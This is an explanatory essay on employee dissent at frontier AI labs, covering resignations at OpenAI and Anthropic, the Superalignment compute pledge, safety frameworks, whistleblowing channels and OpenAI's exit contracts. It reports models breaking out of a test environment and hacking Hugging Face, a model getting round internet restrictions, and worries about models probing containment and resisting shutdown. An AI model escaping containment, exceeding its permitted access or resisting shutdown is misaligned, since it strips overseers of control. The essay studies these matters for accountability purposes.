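# Internal dissent and accountability at AI labs

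## Who raises concerns inside AI labs, and what the concerns are

A growing number of employees at frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have criticised how their employers make decisions, what they disclose and whether they keep their own rules. Most did so as they were leaving. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, gave notice on 14 May 2024 and explained why in a thread on X on 22 May.

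Business Insider reported in *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) that Krueger wanted OpenAI to improve how it makes decisions and answers for them, informs outsiders, keeps records, enforces its policies and uses its own technology. She also wanted it to improve its efforts to reduce harm to equality, rights and the environment. She wrote that she had resigned a few hours before hearing that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were also leaving. They led Superalignment, the OpenAI team that worked on keeping future, far more capable systems under human control. Krueger shared their concerns and had others. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

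The press coverage of her thread contains no particular incident under any of the seven items. They are headings, and in ordinary terms they come to something like this:

- Decision-making is how a company arrives at a choice: who takes part, what evidence they have, and in what order things happen. Managers at a lab that does this well wait for the test results before they announce a launch date.
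- Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for the choice to somebody who can reverse it. When a product goes out with a known fault, the executive who approved it has to explain why to the board.
- Transparency means that people outside the company can learn what they need in order to judge it. A lab might print the bad test results beside the good ones, on the day of release.
- Documentation is the habit of writing down what staff tested, what they decided and why, at the time. An engineer who joins a year later can then open a file and find out why her predecessors thought a model was safe.
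- Policy enforcement means following the rules when they are inconvenient. If the rules require a test and the test is running late, the launch waits. (The phrase could also cover rules for customers, such as a ban on using a chatbot for fraud, which a lab enforces by closing accounts.)
- Care in using the company's own technology means that staff treat a new model in their own offices as something that can go wrong. They give a coding model the files it needs and no more, and somebody checks what it did with them.
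- Mitigation of harms to inequality, rights and the environment means working out who loses from a product and doing something about it. Before selling a tool that ranks job applicants, a lab checks whether the tool marks down equally qualified people from one group. Before building a data centre, it measures what the site will take from the local water supply.

The first five concerns overlap considerably. For example, a board can hardly hold an executive to account for a decision that nobody wrote down, and outsiders cannot tell whether a lab enforced a rule without seeing the test result.

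Krueger also asked readers not to take these worries for "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". In a further post she said that tech companies in general can sow division among the people trying to hold them to account, and so weaken them. Critics of AI companies have tended to fall into two camps, one worried about catastrophe from future systems and the other about discrimination, surveillance and energy use today, and each has at times accused the other of being a distraction. Krueger's seventh item belongs to the second camp, but her support for Sutskever and Leike puts her in the first as well. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, read her remark about division as suggesting that OpenAI was dividing its own ethics, safety and governance teams. Krueger may have meant that, but she referred only to tech companies in general.

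### The staff, the rules and the reports

Policy researchers study how a lab should release and govern its models and how the models affect society. Krueger's manager was Miles Brundage, as CIO News reported in *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had been head of policy research and then senior adviser for "AGI readiness". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a program that can do anything a human can.) According to Goldman, Krueger's exit note pointed to colleagues who were staying to work on public input into AI, wider access to it, confidence-building measures and the company's safety rules. Krueger's background was in public policy. The Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Gretchen Krueger*, lists earlier jobs at the AI Now Institute and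 New York City's economic development agency. She now supports people who resist the race to build more powerful AI, so she is not a neutral party.

Safety staff have more technical jobs. They test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards, or research how to keep AI systems under human control. In the first version of its safety rules, OpenAI assigned a "Preparedness" team to run evaluations, monitor and forecast risks, and report regularly to a senior advisory group. The team would consult other teams, including policy research. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

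Labs publish these rules in safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Fortune (2025) lists among the dangers models that help someone make a biological weapon, models that help hackers, and models that improve themselves and escape human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently", which OpenAI itself decides.

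Labs write these frameworks and can rewrite them. OpenAI revised its own in April 2025 and was rewriting it again by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In July 2026 OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The law now covers part of this. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Its contents list includes risk tiers for cyber attack, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for manipulation and for loss of control. It also includes incident response, security, reporting on models, outside experts, and who in the company is responsible for what.

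A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a lab publishes with a model. It is the main place where outsiders can see how a lab applies its safety framework, since OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings under the framework with each frontier release. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, says he led the drafting of the company's current framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. The blogger thezvi reproduced his account in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

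### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, safety decisions formally pass up through three levels. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, headed by the chief executive, approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee then oversees the decision and can delay a launch, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Individual testers have no veto at any level. It is also unclear from outside how often the upper levels are involved. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, but only that the advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved in its determinations.

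Staff can still stop a release informally. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over security concerns raised by its own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh its greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. This is decent evidence that internal objections sometimes work at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of how objections fare in general, because the public seldom learns of the ones that executives overruled.

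### What insiders can see

Much of the relevant activity happens before release. OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model inside sealed computer environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when customers get it. A system card usually arrives at the third stage. Yet labs already use some systems internally for a long time before release, and have commercial reasons to keep the best ones to themselves, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued. The worry has grown since. In November 2026 Axios drew on more than 20 interviews with people who knew of the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that concern centred on unreleased models, which are usually more capable than the public versions. (The account here follows The New Voice of Ukraine's summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers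 warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).)

An employee who works with a model every day might know that it had misbehaved, that a test had run for two days instead of two weeks, or that a manager had dismissed a result. A regulator who relies on published reports would know little of this. This is roughly why people who study whistleblowing care about staff. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation that had done wrong.

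Insiders do not see everything. A tester may know what a model did but not why executives released it. The April 2025 article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a person who had worked at OpenAI describing the details of safety procedures as "very siloed" even for staff, and notes that OpenAI had not named the members of its Safety Advisory Group. Board members can be worse placed than staff, since most of what they hear comes from the managers they supervise. They may hear the reasons for a release without ever seeing the test results. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) treats this information gap as a serious weakness, given how many high-stakes decisions now go to boards.

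### Exit, voice and what each route costs

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more force when the person making them could plausibly leave. But if the most demanding members leave first, the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

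The easiest way for employees to raise a concern is to tell their manager. This requires no lawyer and breaches no confidentiality, but the manager and everyone else on the team may have a stake in the launch. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists this shared stake among the reasons employees censor themselves. Staff benefit collectively from a release or a rise in the company's market value, so anyone who delays either one deprives colleagues of a benefit.

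An internal hotline lets employees raise concerns without going through their manager. OpenAI had set up an anonymous one by June 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team, where the details of a complaint can suggest who made it, and anonymous reports are harder to follow up. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several American agencies, including the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, run formal "dissent channels", but that fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using them, even though most agencies forbid retaliation.

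An employee who goes to the board bypasses the people who set their pay, but the directors will probably ask those same people whether the complaint is true. Going to a regulator raises legal questions, because the law protects only some disclosures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that whistleblower protection was generally stronger for public employees than for private-sector ones, and private companies build most frontier models. California has since passed its law on frontier labs. Going to the press reaches the largest audience but offers the least protection. A source may breach a confidentiality agreement by talking, and one former OpenAI employee, like many of the other people interviewed for Transformer's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. When a source is anonymous, readers cannot judge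 what that person was in a position to know.

Employees who resign lose their salary, any unvested shares, and all further access to inside information. Some people leaving OpenAI also faced contracts that restricted what they could say afterwards. But those who leave can speak under their own names, and a public resignation can prompt colleagues who remain to speak up. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, employees at several labs pressed their executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, took the opportunity to announce a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, and asked remaining employees to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

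That leverage can be very large, and it does not always favour caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it had judged "not consistently candid", according to Goldman's account. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave if he was not reinstated, and he was back within days. This is probably the clearest case so far of staff overturning a decision at a frontier lab. Employees who leave can also start a competitor. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI put commercial growth above safety, and Anthropic's own staff now raise much the same complaint.

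### What a resignation statement can settle

Krueger's statement appears sincere, and she gave something up to make it. She also says she decided independently of Sutskever and Leike, which adds a little weight because similar conclusions from three people are better evidence when they reached them separately. But "documentation needs improving" is true of almost every company. Without a specific example, a reader cannot tell whether the lab has untidy files or has lost track of why it judged a model safe.

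Other staff statements have the same problem. In June 2024, Platformer observed that the most prominent member of one group of OpenAI critics had made only one specific complaint to the New York Times, about a Microsoft product test, and that Microsoft denied it. The critics may have offered so few specifics because of confidentiality agreements or because they had nothing worse to report, and outsiders cannot tell which. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, which is no easier to check than the critics' charge.

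Robinson's essay does better in this respect. He wrote that in three and a half years he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. OpenAI could refute that by naming one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that a spokesperson instead said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. All of that may be true, but it doesn't address his point about expertise.

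Harder but uneven evidence exists for most of the seven concerns. Contracts show what a company forbade its staff to say. Board records and sworn testimony provide evidence about decision-making and accountability, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. Anyone can compare the date of a system card with the date of a launch. Investigations of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack can establish whether a lab followed its own rules and how carefully it ran its own models. For inequality, rights and the environment, the evidence is mostly research, some of which has led to bitter disputes between the labs and the researchers. When a critic has lost a job, the two sides often disagree about the reason as well.

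## What departing staff have said in public

Jan Leike gave his reasons for leaving OpenAI in a thread on X on 17 May 2024, five days before Krueger gave hers. He had been the company's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his main charge, that OpenAI had let its safety culture take "a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before they reached a breaking point, and that his team had recently struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

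Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In a longer joint reply, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, listed the company's safety work and said there was no proven playbook for building AGI. They did not mention computing power, the part of Leike's complaint that someone could check.

### The 20% computing pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over the next four years. Researchers test their ideas by training and running models on expensive chips, so a safety team without chips can do little beyond theory.

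On 21 May 2024, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it had promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its share had never come close to 20%. One said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

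This ambiguity affects whether OpenAI had broken its pledge by the time Leike left. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It had then promised the team 20 units by July 2027, and if it spread them evenly, it would have provided about four by his departure. A team with 4% would feel very short of computing power, even though OpenAI was on schedule. Kahn's sources therefore make a good case that the team was short, especially as Leike had said so under his own name, but a weaker case that OpenAI had already broken the pledge as written.

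OpenAI's next actions are harder to defend. It broke up the team less than a year into its four-year project. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who belonged to the team, confirmed on his blog that the company was splitting it up and merging it into others (Aaronson, in *Openness on OpenAI*). That summer OpenAI told a group of US senators that the 20% of computing power covered safety work across the whole company and that this had always been the intention. In its 2023 announcement, however, OpenAI had tied the computing power to superintelligence and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Under the later interpretation, OpenAI could presumably count computing power used to stop ChatGPT from giving abusive answers toward the 20%.

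Leike's complaint therefore holds up fairly well, and OpenAI did not keep its pledge as originally stated. It is unknown whether the company has spent 20% of any resource on safety in the broad sense, since it does not appear to have published the figures.

### Other departures from OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, left in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Nobody could test that prediction, because the situation had not arisen. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported his estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone, leaving about 16 of roughly 30, and it named several of those who had gone. He thought they had given up individually, without coordinating. OpenAI responded, in substance, that it was proud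 of its safety record. Kokotajlo was no longer at the company when he made the count, and the total depends on whose work one classes as AGI safety, but OpenAI could have corrected the list of names if it was wrong.

Miles Brundage, Krueger's former manager, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving too. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, placed him in the same series of exits. Brundage fits there in one sense, because he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. But he also wrote that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and that whether a lab was ready now was a separate question from whether it was on track to be ready in time. He left mostly for reasons related to his own work. He wanted more independence and had come to find the company's limits on what he could publish too restrictive, although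 he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and Brundage said it had offered to help with his research.

OpenAI closed Brundage's AGI Readiness team at the same time and moved its members elsewhere. One of them, Rosie Campbell, resigned about a month later. In a farewell message on the company's internal chat, which Futurism reproduced, she said she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", without saying what the shifts were. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that she gave two specific reasons for leaving, Brundage's departure and the end of the team. OpenAI had now closed two teams concerned with very advanced AI within six months, though outsiders have little means of telling whether it carried on their work.

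### Anthropic

For several years most of this criticism fell on OpenAI. Anthropic, which presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, received little of it until 2026.

Mrinank Sharma, who was head of Safeguards Research according to the newsletter Memorandum, resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described his two-page, footnoted letter, which warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. His criticism of the company was much more limited than the headlines suggested. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example, which makes it hard to see what Anthropic could have answered, and the company does not appear to have published a reply.

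Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, was blunter. He announced on X on 7 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic and that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He said that staff at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation, and that staff at Anthropic understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that any rival would be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

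According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. His account of Anthropic is therefore based on about four months there. He told his managers about his concerns and considered moving to a safety job inside the company, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". His background adds some weight to his account, because he built models for a living and had less professional reason than a safety researcher to think safety was neglected.

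Two senior people at Anthropic then agreed with part of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Their comments quickly reached Washington. Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency" in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

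Nolan gives the closest thing to a company reply. Executives at both firms have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. They accept that the consequences can be worse when such a model does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September and called for the whole industry to slow down. He thereby conceded much of Coxon's argument about the race, though Anthropic remains in it.

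Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He told the council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. In that report, he mainly added his view on remedies and gave no new facts about how either of his employers had behaved. Council members were considering a "kill switch" for AI systems that go out of control. Coxon thought it might help in the short term but would not be enough, and he asked for a slowdown in developing frontier models. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also testified. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta attended, the first three after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

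### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's statement is the most useful of the group, because he oversaw OpenAI's safety reports. He led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), so some headlines overstated his role by calling him OpenAI's safety lead. His essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, shortly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch's coverage of his resignation reported no link to the dismissals. Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company".

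Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards in response. He argues that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", because the failures are how the company finds out what to fix. He thinks the method worked well for chatbots, where a bad answer does limited damage and the company can correct it the following week. Agents, which take actions on computers by themselves, can do more damage before anyone notices, so each failure does more harm than the last, and at some point one will be too large to learn from. "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over," he wrote in a passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

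OpenAI has made a serious case for gradual release since at least 2023. It argues that gradual release gives the public and governments time to adapt, and that customers find faults no laboratory test would have found. A company that withheld its models until it was certain of them might then release something far more powerful into a world with no experience of it. Robinson can accept this argument for small failures. The two sides disagree about whether AI has reached the point where a single failure could be very bad, and about who could tell whether it has.

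His main evidence is the Hugging Face attack, along with a later case in which a model got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. He wrote that an environment that allows such incidents "is no place to grow artificial minds", which might turn out more intelligent than people and not do what people want. But both incidents happened during OpenAI's internal testing and training, before any release, so they don't show that OpenAI launches products too early. They are better evidence that OpenAI also has a habit of fixing things afterwards in its internal work, where it has no customers to learn from.

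The first of two changes Robinson wants is for AI companies to borrow from industries that already handle danger well, such as nuclear power stations and busy airports. In an interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he described a mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box before a flight. The passengers are still safe because the airline arranges the work so that one person's mistake cannot bring down the aircraft. He said AI labs have no such arrangement and governments could expect them to have one. He wrote of the labs' know-how, as Constantin reported, that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

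The comparison works well for human error. If a tired engineer misconfigures a test environment, a check by somebody else will probably catch it, just as in a hangar. It works less well for the models. Extra layers of protection help most when they fail for unrelated reasons, and a model skilled enough to break out of one sealed environment may well use the same skill to get out of the next. A model may also look for gaps in its containment, which a reactor does not do. Aviation also became safe partly through trial and error, by investigating crashes, and this was tolerable because it lost one aircraft at a time.

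Robinson seems to know this, and his second change addresses it. Before labs build much more capable systems, he wrote, they need "new science" to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. In the interview he asked what happens when a model is better at getting out of a sealed environment than people are at keeping it in. From then on, he said, safety depends on the model wanting to do the right thing, which he argues current tests cannot guarantee. Labs cannot borrow this science from an older industry. If he is right about the second change, the first would reduce accidents like the one at Hugging Face without dealing with the danger that worries him most, a system that pursues its own aims and resists being shut down. He thinks, with some hesitation, that such a system is still a little way off.

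OpenAI told reporters that it was not letting its models become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The claim about holding models back is true, since OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents did what the company had meant to make impossible. A pause that follows an incident is also consistent with Robinson's description of how the company works.

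In the passages that news outlets quoted, he did not claim that OpenAI misreported a test or left a bad result out of a safety report, though he was better placed than almost anyone to make such a claim. He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". Perhaps the reports were honest, or perhaps confidentiality kept him from discussing them. He had also come to doubt the goal itself, so he would presumably have been somewhat dissatisfied even if OpenAI's safety record had been perfect. He told the interviewer that he had joined to build useful tools, and that a world in which machines do the work no longer seemed such a good idea.

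### Which concerns the statements raise

The table sorts the seven statements by Krueger's list from the previous section. Few of the statements use her terms, so sorting them took some judgement.

| Who and when | Concern | Checkable fact |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Decision-making | Yes: his team lacked computing power |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Decision-making | Not in his reasons for leaving; later, a count of safety staff who had left |
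| Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Decision-making (readiness for AGI); transparency (limits on publishing) | Yes: OpenAI closed his team |
| Campbell, OpenAI, late 2024 | Decision-making | Only the closing of the same team |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Decision-making, loosely | No |
| Coxon, Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Decision-making | Partly: what senior staff believe about extinction, which two of them confirmed |
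| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Decision-making; care in using the company's own technology | Yes: the incidents he cites, and the lack of colleagues from nuclear power or aviation |

All seven are unhappy with how their employer set its priorities. None complains about documentation, although it made up much of Robinson's job. Nobody in the table faults their employer over inequality, rights or the environment, although Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week Sharma left Anthropic, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Krueger listed a wider range of concerns than the better-known people who left before and after her.

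### How much weight the statements can bear

Seven critical statements from companies that employ thousands are very weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks, because people who are content with their employer rarely publish an essay when they leave. One exception is Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year. He wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that everyone he had met there was trying to do the right thing, and that more people worked on safety than outside critics supposed. He said they focused more on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons than on a loss of control, and that OpenAI should publish more of their work. His account is compatible with Leike's, since a company can employ many people on the safety of its current products and still give few resources to the team that worries about superintelligence.

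The most detailed defence of Anthropic has come from Amodei, its chief executive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays Amodei's list of sacrifices the company has made, including supporting California's law on frontier labs, aggressively filtering biological information, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The list answers the charge that Anthropic cares only about winning, but it doesn't address Coxon's statement that people there understood the risks and raced anyway.

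Some former staff may benefit from their criticism. Leike joined Anthropic, which markets itself as safer than OpenAI, within two weeks of criticising OpenAI. That is a reason to discount his remarks about culture, but much less reason to discount what he said about computing power, which other people confirmed. Coxon is harder to suspect of this bias because he criticised both of the labs he had worked for.

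Employees bound by confidentiality risk a lawsuit if they describe a particular test or meeting, but not if they say that the culture has changed. The statements that reach the public therefore tend to be ones that nobody can check.

Some critics seem to have given up a lot of money, though the sums are uncertain. This is good evidence that they believe what they say, but not that they are right. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote that Leike had "apparently" accepted the loss of vested shares in order to speak, which it inferred from OpenAI's standard exit terms. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity there vested, when the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. In November 2026 he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. This presumably means the equity he had earned at OpenAI.

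Agreement from people who stayed is stronger evidence, because they have a salary to lose and can still see what is going on. Hubinger and Marks criticised their employer's readiness under their own names, weeks before its planned share sale. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automated development of AI. This largely answers the objection that only disaffected people complain. But none of them endorsed everything the departing staff said. Hubinger confirmed that Anthropic's staff think AI could kill everyone and that the company lacks a plan. He did not say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and he still works there. Someone can believe both that the danger is enormous and that their own lab is handling it about as well as anyone could.

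The complaints are also fairly consistent over time. William Saunders, who left the Superalignment team in February 2024, said he had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). In January 2025, Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). Coxon said much the same of two companies the following year. But these people know one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from strangers. Campbell left partly because Brundage had, and Coxon met Kokotajlo before resigning and heard from him that it was the right decision. They also agree most about the pressure of the race, which every lab faces and Amodei now acknowledges, and least about whether any particular company broke a rule or hid a result.

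## Exit contracts and the demand for a right to warn

Until May 2024 most people who left OpenAI signed a contract that barred them from criticising the company, so outsiders could learn very little from their silence. Piper (2024) disclosed the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May, the same day Leike posted his thread. Five days later Vox published a second article with the documents.

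### What a leaver signed

OpenAI's leverage over departing employees came from their equity, a stake in the company that often made up most of what they expected to earn there. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule set in the contract. People at technology companies think of vested equity much as they do salary already in the bank. Because OpenAI was private, employees couldn't sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for the company to arrange a sale, known as a tender offer.

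According to Vox, a departure went roughly like this:

1. The leaver received termination papers. One letter told anyone with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. (A release of claims is a promise not to sue.)
2. The agreement went much further than a release. It forbade the leaver to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life, and even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.
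3. Some people had far less than 60 days. In two cases the papers expired after seven. When one leaver asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and heard that not signing "could impact your equity".
4. One leaver refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him papers with a different threat: unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them.
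5. Signing did not end the matter, because a person who signed and later criticised OpenAI could lose the equity too.

In return for the promise, OpenAI offered departing employees only what they had already earned. Companies that want such a promise usually offer extra severance pay, so someone who would rather be free to speak can turn the money down and be no worse off. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that OpenAI's approach was "egregious and unusual".

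The ban on mentioning the agreement probably did much to sustain the practice, since former employees could not warn people about to join. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the practice back to 2017, while OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dated the equity provision to 2019. AIWI also cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

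It is unclear whether a court would have upheld the terms. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted that the US labour board had severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2023, though not for supervisors. I doubt this reassured departing employees who had a week to decide whether to sign.

### Kokotajlo's choice

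Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. According to AIWI, news outlets estimated his vested equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. In a forum thread started by simeon_c, he clarified that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family kept.

At the top estimate, signing would have left the family with about $2.35 million, and refusing would have left it with about $350,000. Even if he refused, he would still owe OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

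OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so it might not have carried out the threat, but departing employees had no way of knowing that. If an employee had $2 million at stake and put the chance of losing it at one in four, refusing to sign would mean an expected loss of $500,000. That is a lot to give up for someone with no particular criticism in mind. So it isn't surprising that most people signed, and we need not assume that they were all hiding something terrible.

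Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. One participant in the thread asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another thought not, because a secret promise not to criticise a major AI company should disqualify a person from leading work on AI safety, especially on policy. Kokotajlo had already made his decision when Vox published its first article. AIWI reports that OpenAI contacted him within three hours, and the company then promised that people who had refused to sign would keep their equity, so in the end he probably did not have to make the sacrifice.

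### What Altman knew, and what OpenAI withdrew

On 18 May Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any company document and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The documents make this harder to believe. On 10 April 2023 Altman signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. They contained the 60-day rule, let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the letter to leavers that contained the 60-day rule. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI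 did not directly answer.

Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by their lawyers, so Altman's signature shows that he could have read the clauses, not that he did. AIWI's claim that he knew about the provisions goes further than the documents support. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the letter he signed stated the rule in one plain sentence. He told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was "on me", but company representatives were still using the threat against departing employees that spring. Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI threatened its employees' savings for about five years without any senior executive noticing, which is itself a fairly serious failure of accountability.

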